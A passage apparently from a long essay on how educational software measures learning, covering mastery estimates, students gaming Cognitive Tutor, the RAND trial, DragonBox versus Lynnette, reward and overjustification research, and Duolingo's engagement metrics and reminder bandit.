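Two correct answers are just enough to pass the threshold (the unrounded estimate is 0.952), while a student who starts with a mistake needs three correct answers after it. If the four numbers are right, a student who passes 20 skills with an estimate of exactly 0.95 on each will, on average, not know one of them. Designers could raise the threshold to 0.98, but then a student who began with two correct answers would need a third, even though most such students already know the skill.

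The mastery estimate is a proxy for learning, based only on students' answers inside the tutor, on the tutor's own kinds of problems and with hints available. It also rests partly on assumptions. In the example, the rise from 0.75 to 0.79 comes from the learning rate the developers chose, and the tutor would have added it even if the student had learned nothing from the step. If the developers lowered the guess rate from 0.20 to 0.10, the same correct answer would raise the estimate to 0.86 before the learning step, even though the student would know no more algebra. The standard model also leaves out forgetting, so a skill mastered in October still counts as mastered in June.

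However, using estimated mastery as a proxy for learning does little to reward the tutor for influencing what students want. The tutor chooses problems and hints, and in most schools the timetable determines when students use it. A student who finishes a skill quickly and never wants to see it again still satisfies the mastery rule.

### Gaming the system

Students who want to finish a section have a reason to satisfy the rule without learning. In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues described students in Cognitive Tutor classes who were "gaming the system", exploiting the tutor's hints and feedback to get correct answers and move ahead without working out the problems. A student might click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or type 1, 2, 3 and so on until the tutor accepts a number.

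Baker's team had observers record students' behaviour in classrooms. Gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they recorded, including chatting. Students who gamed often scored lower on the final test than students who never did, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge. This is a correlation, so gaming may partly be a sign that a student is already struggling.

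The team also trained a program to detect gaming from the tutor's logs, using the observers' records as examples. Useful signs include quick runs of wrong answers or hint requests on steps the student probably doesn't know. The team wanted to identify the students who gamed and learned poorly, because others gamed and still did well. Some of those who did well may have been skipping work they could already do.

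Gaming can make the mastery estimate too low or too high. In the usual version of knowledge tracing, only the first action on a step counts, and asking for a hint counts as an error. With the numbers above, if a student clicked through the hints on every step, the estimate would fall to about 0.17 and stay there, because the learning update would then add back what each "error" takes away. That is far too low for a student who knew the skill and just wanted to finish the section. The student would still move on, because the tutor promotes anyone who runs out of problems.

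Guessing can make the estimate too high. Trying one number after another doesn't help much, because only the first attempt counts, but some steps are easier to guess than the model assumes. Suppose a step offers two answers, so the real guess rate is 0.50, but the model uses 0.20. A correct answer should raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.55 before the update for learning, but the tutor raises it to 0.75. Three correct answers in a row are enough to pass 0.95, even from the lowest level the estimate can reach. A student who guesses at random on two-choice steps has about an even chance of getting three in a row right within ten steps.

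Designers can replace menus with text boxes or make students wait between hints, and some have made practice more like a game in the hope that students will take it more seriously. None of these changes measures what a student can do without the tutor, so researchers need a separate test for that.

### The RAND trial

The largest test of Cognitive Tutor was a trial by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who published the main results in 2014. It included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in 52 districts across seven states, according to Sales and Pane. The researchers matched similar schools within each state and randomly assigned some to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, while the others kept their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. Students took an algebra test at the start and end of the year. Schools got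 only the support that Carnegie Learning would normally provide.

The trial tested a whole course, including textbooks and a different style of classroom teaching, so the results below are not effects of the software alone. The recommended schedule was two days a week on the software and three in class, according to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (What Works Clearinghouse, 2016), a review by a US government service that rates education research. Results are in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error.

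| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

Only the second-year effect in high schools was clearly different from zero. The Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the trial, reports in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* that this effect would move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. By Kraft's benchmarks, this is a large effect for an education programme. For comparison, Oreopoulos and Low found that assigning students to use Khan Academy with its chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year.

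Teachers' experience may explain why the second year went better. Kulik and Fletcher describe an earlier study of a geometry tutor in which the effect was 0.96 SD with a teacher who had used such software before and −0.23 SD with two who had not. The two inexperienced users marked papers while the students worked at the computers. The experienced teacher walked around the room, helping students who were stuck and giving the others harder questions. Three teachers are too few to show that this caused the difference, but the pattern fits the RAND results.

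More use of the software doesn't explain the improvement. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, examined the logs of 18 high schools that used the tutor in the trial. The median student spent 33.5 hours on the software and completed 309 problems in the first year, compared with 23.8 hours and 228 problems in the second. Someone judging the product by hours of use would have preferred the first year, when it had no detectable benefit. But use varied a lot between states and rose in some, so the overall fall doesn't show that using the software less helped anyone.

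### How much did mastery matter?

In the same logs, students reached mastery in about 85% of the sections they worked on in the first year and 81% in the second. In most of the other sections, students were promoted after running out of problems. Teachers moved students on by hand in about 1% of sections in the first year and 2% in the second, but in Texas the figure rose from 3% to 14%. Schools there had also switched almost entirely to customised versions of the course, which changed the order of topics.

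Israni and colleagues found that some teachers moved students forward when they had fallen behind their classmates, some moved large parts of a class forward on the same day, and some skipped a particular section for nearly everyone. Schools accounted for much more of the variation in these decisions than individual students did, which suggests that many of the decisions depended more on local policy than on what a student knew.

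So schools followed the mastery rule less closely in the year when the course worked better. But Israni and colleagues estimated that moving students on before mastery lowered their final test scores, although the effect varied widely between classrooms. These findings are compatible because teachers moved students by hand so rarely that a harmful effect would have made little difference to the average, and better teaching in the second year could easily have outweighed it.

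Sales and Pane also asked whether the course helped students more if they mastered more sections. Students in the comparison schools never used the tutor, so they had no mastery rate. Sales and Pane used background information such as earlier test scores to estimate how often each of those students would have reached mastery, then compared similar students across the two groups. The analysis covered 5,308 high-school students from the second year.

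If anything, the course helped students more if they mastered fewer sections. The evidence is weak, because a simple version of the analysis was also consistent with no difference or a difference in the other direction. Students who often fail to reach mastery also differ in other ways, and may have gained more because ordinary lessons suited them badly. The result still counts against using the share of sections mastered to measure how much the tutor helps. That share also depends on how hard the sections are. In the logs, students mastered 92% of sections in the most basic course, 83% in Algebra I and 75% in more advanced courses.

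Other analyses that Israni and colleagues summarise found larger effects for students who attempted more sections, and smaller effects for students who used unusually much or unusually little help. Heavy use of help could be a sign of gaming or of work that was too hard.

### Teaching to the test

A tutor teaches to the test when it prepares students for the particular questions on a test at the expense of the wider subject. This may partly explain why Kulik and Fletcher found much larger effects on locally written tests than on standardised ones.

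For Cognitive Tutor alone, the average effects were 0.76 SD on local tests and 0.12 SD on standardised ones. Kulik and Fletcher point out that this difference explains why early reviews, which relied on local tests, reported large benefits, while later reviews, which relied on standardised tests, found little or none.

Standardised tests were more common in large studies, in mathematics, and in schools than in universities, so any of these differences could explain some of the gap. But a few studies used both kinds of test, which makes the comparison fairer.

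| Cognitive Tutor study | Local test (SD) | Standardised questions (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Early algebra version, 1997 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Grade 7, 2001 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Grade 8, 2002 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Ma and colleagues partly disagree. In their review, they combined 107 comparisons from studies of many tutoring systems and found an overall effect of 0.41 SD, with 0.41 on tests written by researchers and 0.42 on standardised tests. These averages allow the true effect to differ between studies, which gives small studies a fair amount of weight. When they instead assumed a single true effect, which gives large studies much more weight, the effects were 0.40 on researchers' tests and 0.27 on standardised ones. The larger studies with standardised tests must therefore have tended to find smaller effects. Ma and colleagues consider the first method more accurate because tutors and classrooms vary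 so much.

Their sample also differed from Kulik and Fletcher's. It had 19 comparisons that used standardised tests, while Kulik and Fletcher had only nine studies that used standardised tests alone. It also included comparisons with textbooks and simpler software as well as ordinary classes. The gap may therefore be large for Cognitive Tutor and small for tutors in general. The best evidence on Cognitive Tutor itself comes from the three studies that gave both kinds of test, all of which found a gap.

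One explanation is that the tutor teaches narrowly, so students get good at problems set out the way the tutor sets them out but can do little with the skill elsewhere. Kulik and Fletcher prefer the explanation that standardised tests don't measure much of what students learned. Students had to solve problems on the local tests, while the standardised tests were mostly multiple choice and put more weight on recognising the right answer. On this view, the tutor improved problem solving without weakening students' ability to recognise right answers.

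Several findings support Kulik and Fletcher. They excluded studies whose tests reused questions from the lessons, so the large local effects don't come from students having seen the answers. An earlier review of mastery learning, most of it without tutoring software, also found larger effects on local tests (0.57 SD) than on standardised ones (0.29 SD). Local tests can be very demanding. The US Navy's Digital Tutor, which trains computer technicians, produced effects of 1.97 and 3.18 SD in two evaluations that included a four-hour written exam and an oral exam before a review board. In the second, teams of technicians also handled real requests for help. Only 32 students used the tutor across the two evaluations, but it would be hard to pass exams like these by learning a few question types.

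The RAND trial complicates this explanation, because its final test was multiple choice and the second-year high schools still improved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, Sales, Prihar and colleagues examined the test's 32 questions separately. In the first year, high-school students in the Cognitive Tutor group did worse than the others on several questions about manipulating algebraic expressions. In the second year these losses disappeared, and the clearest gains were on questions about the graphs of functions. For a student with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the effects typically differed between questions by about 4 percentage points.

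Some of the test also covered material that many students had not reached in the software. Four of the 32 questions were about quadratic equations and functions, which begin at the 22nd of 37 units in the standard course shown in Israni and colleagues' charts. The median student worked on 9 units in the first year and 10 in the second, so a student following the standard order would have stopped about a dozen units before quadratics. Students could have learned quadratics from the textbook or the teacher, but a low score on those questions is weak evidence of how well the software teaches the units that students did work on.

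If narrow teaching were the main explanation, the gains should be largest on the test questions closest to what students had practised. Sales and colleagues checked this for ASSISTments, a free homework platform that raised maths scores by 0.18 SD in a trial in Maine. For each test question, they counted the problems students had worked on the same topic, and found little or no relationship between that count and the size of the gain. Matching problems to questions took a lot of judgement, so it may have been too rough to show a relationship. They have not published the same comparison for Cognitive Tutor.

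Standardised tests probably miss some of what Cognitive Tutor teaches, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much. A better test would use open problems in unfamiliar forms, written by someone with no stake in the product. Until one exists, a company can truthfully advertise an average effect of 0.76 SD, while a sceptic can truthfully put the same product's effect at 0.12 SD. A company that tunes its software against the local test also has an incentive to keep that test close to the lessons.

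### A redesign that raised mastery but not test scores

A tutor's estimate of learning can improve when test scores do not. Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026) showed this in an experiment reported in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. They redesigned four units of MathTutor, a different middle-school tutor that also estimates mastery by knowledge tracing.

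Lyu and colleagues began with the logs of 103 earlier students and plotted how errors on each skill declined with practice. If the errors don't decline smoothly, the designers may have lumped two skills together. In a unit on reading graphs, for instance, the tutor treated every point as if students could read its value directly, but some points lay between the grid lines, so students had to work out the value. In the equation units, subtracting −3 was harder than subtracting 3, but the tutor counted them as the same skill. The researchers split such skills apart and added practice on the hard ones. They also changed how the tutor chose problems, and let it fill in the remaining steps of an equation once its estimates of the student's mastery had reached 95% for all the skills involved.

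The classroom experiment involved 123 students in five schools. Each student used one version for three sessions of 20 to 25 minutes and took a test, then did the same with the other version. Half began with the original and half with the redesign. The tutor gave no hints or feedback during the tests.

| Outcome | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain on the test (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.20 |
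| Active minutes in the tutor | 31.6 | 38.9 |
| Total estimated mastery, added up over skills | 7.30 | 8.96 |
| Average estimated mastery per skill | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Students were active for about 23% longer in the redesigned tutor, and their total estimated mastery was higher. Test gains and average mastery per skill did not differ significantly. Total mastery rose mainly because the redesigned version covered five more skills, each of which added to the sum. That could be a benefit, since students practised more skills in the same number of lessons with no significant drop in average mastery. But a designer who rewarded the tutor for total mastery could also raise the reward by dividing the subject into more skills.

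Lyu and colleagues suggest that the test missed some of the benefit because it had no questions on reading points between grid lines, one of the skills they had added. They also think that students had too little time. Average mastery stayed below 70% in both versions, short of the 95% threshold, and an earlier redesign of the same kind did raise test scores in a month-long study. Both explanations are plausible, but the test gain was the outcome they had committed to in advance, while the comparisons of time and mastery were exploratory. The redesign was also supposed to reduce practice on skills that students had already mastered, but there was no reliable evidence that it did.

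The extra active time is harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues call it productive and suggest that motivation, which they did not measure, may have contributed. Students did not complete significantly more steps overall, although they did in one unit on graphs and equations. They may have been thinking harder about harder problems or just taking longer over them. The minutes and mastery estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a test that covered the new skills would have been a better guide.

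## DragonBox and Lynnette: a game and a tutor for the same algebra

DragonBox 12+ is a commercial game about solving equations. Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven at Carnegie Mellon University developed Lynnette, a tutor for the same skill. When they tried both in the same classrooms, students who played the game completed about four times as many problems and enjoyed the lessons more, but students who used the tutor did better on a paper test.

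Long and Aleven first described the experiment in *Gamification of Joint Student/System Control over Problem Selection* (2014) and compared the two designs further in *Educational Game and Intelligent Tutoring System* (2017). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fun and Games*, Aleven doubted the claim in a Forbes headline that video games could teach algebra in about 42 minutes.

### Solving an equation in each program

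Lynnette works much like Cognitive Tutor. It uses 73 rules to recognise a student's steps and a mastery rule to decide when the student moves up a level. Its five levels run from equations like x + a = b to equations like a(bx + c) + d = e. For some steps, students also have to state which transformation they used. Lynnette accepts some roundabout solutions with a warning, but rejects steps that are correct but useless.

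In DragonBox, the two halves of the screen stand for the two sides of an equation, and the player moves cards until a box is alone on one side. At first the cards show monsters instead of numbers. Two cards with the same picture in opposite colours cancel out, as 5 and −5 do. Algebraic symbols gradually replace the monsters over ten chapters of 20 problems each. According to *The Impacts of Three Educational Technologies on Algebraic Understanding* (Decker-Woodrow, Mason and colleagues, 2023), the designers did not want students to see DragonBox as a maths game, and the game never explicitly connects the cards to mathematical properties.

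### More problems, more fun, less algebra

The experiment began with 267 seventh and eighth graders from 15 classes in three schools. Long and Aleven randomly assigned the students in each class to six groups, one with DragonBox and five with different versions of Lynnette. The students used their assigned program for five 42-minute lessons, and 190 of them attended every day and took both tests. Both programs cover four of the six types of equations on the test, and only DragonBox covers the other two.

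| Outcome | DragonBox | Lynnette (average of five groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems completed | 140 | 36 |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Score on shared types, before and after | 32%, 37% | 35%, 49% |
| Score on DragonBox-only types, before and after | 33%, 31% | 30%, 31% |

The players did not improve significantly on the shared types. The tutor groups did, and finished 0.33 SD ahead of the players after Long and Aleven adjusted for pretest scores. Normalised gain was about 0.22 for Lynnette and 0.07 for DragonBox. Neither program helped with the DragonBox-only types. This is a worse result for the game, because the average player had completed seven chapters and the first six cover all the rules needed for the test.

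A questionnaire also measured how accurately students judged their own skill. In their summary of the experiment, Decker-Woodrow and colleagues report that DragonBox players became no more confident. So although the players did not learn much written algebra from the game, they do not seem to have believed that they had.

A company that judged the two programs by problems completed, levels reached or enjoyment would have chosen DragonBox. Long and Aleven think much of the game's publicity was based on this mistake, because progress through the levels is so easy to see.

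### Why success in the game did not transfer

A student who subtracts 5 from the left side of 3x + 5 = 20 on paper must remember to subtract it from the right side too. DragonBox prompts the player to do this, and Aleven told Carnegie Mellon University that such prompts give students too much support. The player may have learned a rule that Cognitive Tutor, which uses condition-and-action rules, would write as "if the game prompts for a card on the other side, put one there". That prompt never appears on paper, so the player would have no rule to apply.

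The pictures may cause a similar problem. A player can learn that a light monster and a dark monster cancel out without realising that the same rule applies to 5 and −5. The publisher provides a guide to help teachers make these connections, but it is not known how well it works. Aleven also pointed out that players never have to write an equation. That is a gap in the game, but it can't explain these results, because the test supplied the equations.

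Decker-Woodrow and colleagues describe a much more favourable result from the game's developers and the University of Washington. After 90 minutes with a combined version of two DragonBox games, 93% of students could answer three algebra problems in a row. This figure alone does not show how many could have done so beforehand or on paper.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The experiment compared two products, so it can't show that a learning objective works better than an engagement objective. DragonBox and Lynnette differ in their notation, in how much they prompt students and in whether students have to explain their steps. DragonBox players also spent about a minute and a half on each problem, while Lynnette users spent nearly six minutes. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

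Long and Aleven were also testing their own tutor, and they left out the 77 students who missed a day or a test. They tested students straight after the last lesson, so the results do not show how much either group remembered later.

Decker-Woodrow and colleagues ran a larger trial in which DragonBox did better. They randomly assigned more than 3,600 seventh graders to one of four programs for nine half-hour sessions during the 2020–21 school year. Two were algebra games: DragonBox and From Here to There!, which uses ordinary algebraic notation from the start. The other two were online problem sets, with hints and feedback either immediately or only at the end of each set. Half the students dropped out or missed a test, which left 1,850.

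| Group | Score before, out of 10 | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| DragonBox | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| From Here to There! | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Problem sets, immediate feedback | 4.94 | 4.58 |
| Problem sets, feedback at the end | 4.70 | 4.29 |

Scores fell in all four groups, perhaps partly because of the pandemic, and the benefit of DragonBox was a smaller decline. Decker-Woodrow and colleagues estimated its advantage over problem sets with feedback at the end as 0.24 SD, or 0.27 SD after adjusting for students' backgrounds, earlier scores and number of sessions. The adjustments matter because the simple difference between the two groups' declines is only about 0.1 SD. Kahoot!, which now publishes the game under its own name, announced that playing it had "significantly boosted" students' scores.

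The two experiments may be compatible. Long and Aleven compared DragonBox with a tutor that helped at every step, while Decker-Woodrow and colleagues compared it with exercises that gave no help until the end. The tests also differed, as the larger trial used ten multiple-choice questions, only three of which tested procedures such as solving for a variable. *Examining shifts in conceptual knowledge* (2023) found that players of both games improved on conceptual questions and kept the improvement, while their scores on procedures rose by midyear and then fell. DragonBox may therefore teach the ideas of algebra better than the written methods, although Long and Aleven found no improvement on conceptual questions in any of their groups.

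The larger trial also casts some doubt on the idea that pictures are the main problem, because the game with ordinary notation had an estimated effect about half as large as DragonBox's.

### Stars that encouraged the wrong practice

Games often award stars for each level and let players repeat a level to earn more. Long and Aleven tested both features in four of the Lynnette groups. Two groups could earn rewards for each problem, up to a trophy, based on their steps, hints and errors. The other two received no rewards. Within each pair, one group could redo completed problems and the other could only choose new ones.

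Among students who could redo problems, those without stars improved from 40% to 52% on the whole test, including its conceptual questions, while those with stars improved only from 44% to 46%. Long and Aleven put the difference at 0.72 SD after adjusting for scores on the first test. Stars made no significant difference among students who could not redo problems.

Redoing problems may explain this result. In the logs, 16 of 33 students with stars redid at least one problem from start to finish, compared with 7 of 31 students without stars. Students who restarted problems more often also learned less. A student can earn more stars by repeating an equation with a familiar solution, but a new equation gives better practice. The groups were small, and Long and Aleven had expected stars to help, so the result needs to be replicated.

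These stars rewarded competence in that students earned them by solving problems well. They still encouraged worse practice, because each star measured performance on one problem, which students could improve without getting better at algebra in general. Students with stars also enjoyed the tutor no more than students without them.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues describe one in which rewards led players to spend more time and replay more problems, and another in which rewards improved players' opinions of a game but not their behaviour or learning. They also describe a maths game that taught more than an equivalent program without the game features, apparently because students gamed the system less.

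Gamified lessons seem to help on average. Sailer and Homner's *The Gamification of Learning* (2020), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), found effects of 0.49 SD on knowledge and skills, 0.36 SD on motivation and 0.25 SD on behaviour. The effect on knowledge held up in the more rigorous studies, but the effects on motivation and behaviour were less stable. These averages also combine many different designs, and they don't show what students choose to do after the points are removed.

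### The overjustification effect

Rewarding people for something they already enjoy can make them less interested in it. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, because the reward adds a second reason to one that was already sufficient. A child who draws for fun and then draws for prizes may come to see the prizes as the reason, and draw less when the prizes stop. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, describe a classic 1973 experiment in which researchers gave children a "good player" award for an art activity. Children who expected the award were less interested in the activity afterward, but those who received it as a surprise were not.

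The same three psychologists had pooled 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999). They included only activities that people found at least moderately interesting, and only measurements taken after the rewards had ended. Most of the experiments measured whether people carried on with the activity when they no longer had to (free choice), and many also measured how interesting people said it was. The table gives effects from the 2001 article, in standard deviations. "Prize" covers money, objects and symbolic awards such as trophies.

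| Reward | Free choice | Stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Unexpected prize | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Prize for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Prize for finishing | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Prize for doing well | −0.28 | −0.01 |

The effects of unexpected prizes could be due to chance, and so could the effect on stated interest of prizes for doing well. In the 1999 abstract, the effect on free choice of prizes for finishing is somewhat smaller, at −0.36.

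Deci and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people can take a reward as a sign that they are good at something, which increases their interest, or feel controlled by it, which reduces their interest. Praise mostly has the first effect, a prize for just taking part mostly has the second, and a prize for doing well has both. In the six experiments where some people received less than the full prize and the comparison group got no feedback, the effect on free choice was −0.88. A classroom where only the best students earn every star looks more like those experiments than the ones where everybody wins.

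Praise can also reduce motivation. It increased free choice among college students by 0.43 SD, but its effect on children was small and could be due to chance. In five experiments that compared styles of praise, informative praise increased motivation by 0.66 SD, while praise that pressured people reduced it by 0.44 SD. A tutor's praise could therefore help or harm a student's interest, depending on its wording.

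### The dispute over rewards

By contrast, a 1994 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that rewards did not reduce motivation overall, and the two told teachers that there was no reason to avoid rewards. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, included measurements taken while people were still being rewarded, and sometimes used unsuitable comparison groups. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the analysis by Deci's group.

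The argument continued for years. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999) that their critics had abandoned or failed to defend many of their earlier claims. Cameron, Banko and Pierce responded with another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. They accepted that rewards can do harm when people expect them for an interesting task and the rewards depend little on how well they perform. But they denied that this was a general effect, and found that rewards closely tied to performance were harmless or even helpful.

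The two sides mainly disagree about how common the harm is and whether rewarding good performance avoids it. They disagree less about prizes for simply taking part, which resemble points for opening an app.

The effect of rewards also depends on whether the student already liked the activity. In experiments that included both kinds of task, Deci and colleagues found that prizes reduced free choice by 0.68 SD for interesting tasks but had no significant effect for dull ones. A tutor that gives everyone the same badges may therefore do the most harm to students who already liked algebra, since those who hate it have little interest to lose. This is an inference, because most of the evidence comes from short experiments with prizes and money, not from months of badges in software.

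### Do games help students who game the system?

Game features might help these students if they make the work less frustrating, but they might also give them more to exploit. Vanacore and colleagues investigated this with data from the larger DragonBox trial.

Vanacore and colleagues could observe gaming only in the group whose problem sets gave immediate hints and feedback. A program divided those students' logs into 20-second clips and checked them for 13 suspicious patterns. It found gaming in about 5% of the clips, and 94% of the students gamed at least once. The researchers then used earlier test scores and other background information to estimate how much students in the other groups would have gamed with the same problem sets. This let them compare similar students across the four programs.

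DragonBox raised scores by about 0.08 SD compared with immediate feedback, with no clear difference between likely gamers and other students. From Here to There! had almost no effect on the average student and probably made likely gamers do worse. Vanacore and colleagues suggest that the game's more abstract goals frustrated likely gamers.

Delaying hints and feedback until the end of each problem set lowered the average student's score by about 0.10 SD. The loss was smaller for students with a higher estimated tendency to game the system, and the delay may have helped the roughly 5% with the strongest tendency. There is about a 10% chance that the true pattern runs the other way. Even if the pattern is real, delaying help for everyone would harm most of the class to benefit a few students. Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding immediate help only while a student is gaming, but they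 have not tested this, and it could frustrate the student further.

None of the programs came close to closing the gap in scores between likely gamers and other students.

### What lasts after the rewards stop

The best evidence of a lasting change in what learners want comes from the overjustification experiments, which found a change for the worse. Deci and colleagues checked whether the effect of prizes on children faded. It was between −0.40 and −0.53 SD whether researchers measured free choice immediately, a few days later or at least a week later. If anything, it was strongest at the longest delay. The effect therefore lasted too long to be brief disappointment about losing the prizes, though this doesn't show that it is permanent. Praise increased free choice even after the praise stopped, but Deci and colleagues did not report a similar check on how long that increase lasted.

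Students using Lynnette redid more problems while there were stars to earn, but nobody checked what they chose to do afterwards, so this shows only a change in activity. The DragonBox enjoyment ratings were collected at the end of the last lesson and were about the game, so students may have wanted to play more DragonBox without wanting to do more algebra. The trials of problem sets and delayed hints measured test scores, so they provide little evidence about preferences.

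To detect a loss of interest, a company would have to stop giving some students rewards and see whether they still practised. Otherwise, it will log plenty of practice from students who might no longer practise without rewards.

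## Duolingo: engagement as the first condition of learning

Duolingo is an app that teaches languages, and more recently maths, music and chess, through short lessons that resemble a mobile game. Most of its users pay nothing, and nobody makes them open it. Timetables and teachers kept students working on Cognitive Tutor and Lynnette, but Duolingo has to keep its users coming back itself. The company therefore treats engagement as a precondition for learning.

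### One click from TikTok

In a May 2026 interview for Masters of Scale's *Duolingo’s battle for learning in an AI world*, Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, said that an English speaker needs about 500 hours to learn Spanish, and that putting in the hours matters more than how good each hour is. He compared this to exercise, where using a machine every day matters more than whether it is a treadmill or an elliptical trainer. At 15 minutes a day, 500 hours takes about five and a half years, so most people who fail to learn Spanish probably fail because they stop practicing.

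A teacher can frustrate pupils without losing them, because they have to stay. Duolingo's learners can switch to Instagram or TikTok at any time, so von Ahn thinks the app has to frustrate them less than a classroom would. He accepted that Duolingo is "probably" teaching "a little less" as a result, in return for "a lot more time".

If an easier lesson teaches 20% less per hour, learners have to spend 25% more time to learn the same amount, and any time beyond that is a net gain. In simulations, AI-Tutor kept more learners by starting with easier words, which gives some support to the idea that easier lessons can increase total learning. But AI-Tutor's reward counted only learning, while a company that counts users could make lessons easier even when that reduces total learning.

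Von Ahn said that engagement and learning "mostly go hand-in-hand", and that even people who call themselves serious learners do more when the app is more fun. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, the company's engineers often found trade-offs between how much people were learning and how engaged they were, and built Birdbrain to balance the two. Birdbrain predicts how likely a learner is to get a given exercise right. After each answer, it updates its estimates of the learner's ability and the exercise's difficulty. Another program uses the predictions to choose exercises for the next lesson.

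Even with a prediction of this kind, someone has to decide how hard a lesson should be by weighing enjoyment against learning. A learner may enjoy an exercise they have a 95% chance of getting right more than one they have a 70% chance of getting right, but learn more from the harder one.

### Users before revenue

In 2026 Duolingo decided to put user growth ahead of revenue growth. Its goal is 100 million daily users by 2028, according to The Next Web's *Duolingo beat every estimate Wall Street had* (2026), and its shares fell 14% when it told investors. Von Ahn gave two reasons in the interview. He expects AI to change how most people learn over the next few years and wants as much of that market as possible, and he disliked seeing user growth slow in late 2025.

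Growth has since picked up. Duolingo (2025) announced passing 50 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. The later figures below come from The Next Web, Customer Experience Dive (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | Just over 50 | 36% |
| First, 2026 | 56.5 | 21% |
| Second, 2026 | 58.7 | 23% |
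| Third, 2026 | 64.9 | 29% |

For free users, this is an improvement on maximising revenue. Only about 10% of monthly users pay, but they bring in about 90% of the revenue. Von Ahn explained that showing two advertisements after a lesson instead of one makes many more people subscribe, but that too many advertisements would drive away those who don't. Under the new strategy, the company has removed some obstacles in the free version, lengthened most free trials from a week to a month and given everyone access to a feature that explains wrong answers.

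The retention figure that Duolingo watches most closely is the share of current daily users who come back the next day. Pulse 2.0 (2026) reports that retention reached a record 84%, and von Ahn said the next-day rate had risen by about one percentage point in a year. That sounds trivial, but it compounds. Suppose that 10 million people who didn't use the app yesterday open it each day. If 83% of each day's users return the next day, the total settles at

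$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.83} \approx 58.8 \text{ million}$$

If 84% return, it settles at 62.5 million, which is 6% more. Bringing back one more user in a hundred is therefore very valuable to the company, whatever those users do in their lessons.

In the third quarter, Duolingo also set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide employee bonus that depends on growth in daily users, according to 24/7 Wall St. Von Ahn called the user figures evidence that the company's focus on teaching quality and user growth was working. They are good evidence of user growth but weaker evidence of better teaching, since better reminders might also attract users.

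### Choosing a reminder

Duolingo sends practice reminders every day. In 2020 it described how an algorithm learned to choose them, though the current system may differ. The algorithm is a bandit, like those that choose hints, and it chooses among message templates that staff wrote in advance. A blog post by Duolingo (2020) compares the templates to slot machines, with a completed lesson as the payout.

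An ordinary bandit, which favours whichever template has most often been followed by a lesson, works badly here for two reasons. First, some templates suit only some learners. A message about a streak makes no sense to somebody without one, and people with long streaks tend to do a lesson whatever message they get, so a template for them looks effective even if it changes nothing. Second, a message loses its effect when the same person keeps seeing it.

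Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, who worked on the system, dealt with both problems in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). A template "sleeps" when a learner isn't eligible for it, and "recovers" its appeal as time passes since the learner last saw it. In simplified form, each template's score for a learner is

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{sent}} - p_{\text{other}}}{p_{\text{other}}} - \gamma \cdot 2^{-d/h}$$

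Here p_sent is the share of learners who completed a lesson after getting this template, and p_other is the share among learners who were eligible for it but got a different one. The last term is a penalty for repetition, which starts at γ and halves every h days, where d is the number of days since the learner last saw the template. Duolingo based the penalty on the forgetting curve it uses for vocabulary.

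Here is an example with invented numbers. A streak reminder leads to a lesson 60% of the time, but learners eligible for it do a lesson 59% of the time after other reminders. A "Time for French" message leads to a lesson 20% of the time, compared with 19% for other reminders to the same kind of learner. The streak reminder has three times the raw success rate, but its relative improvement is only 1.7%, compared with 5.3% for the French message.

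Suppose that γ is 0.05 and h is 10 days, and that a learner is eligible for both messages and has never seen the streak reminder. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It finds the templates for which the learner is eligible.
2. It scores them. If the learner got the French message yesterday, the penalty reduces its score from 0.053 to about 0.006, below the streak reminder's 0.017. If the learner got it ten days ago, its score is about 0.028 and it comes out ahead.
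3. It picks a template at random, with higher chances for higher scores, so that it also keeps learning about the others.
4. It records whether the learner completed a lesson, and uses the result to update the estimates.

Duolingo analysed about 200 million reminders, sent over 34 days, to find out which messages worked best. Yancey and Settles report that a new algorithm for choosing reminders increased daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. With today's user base, a 0.5% gain would mean about 325,000 more daily users.

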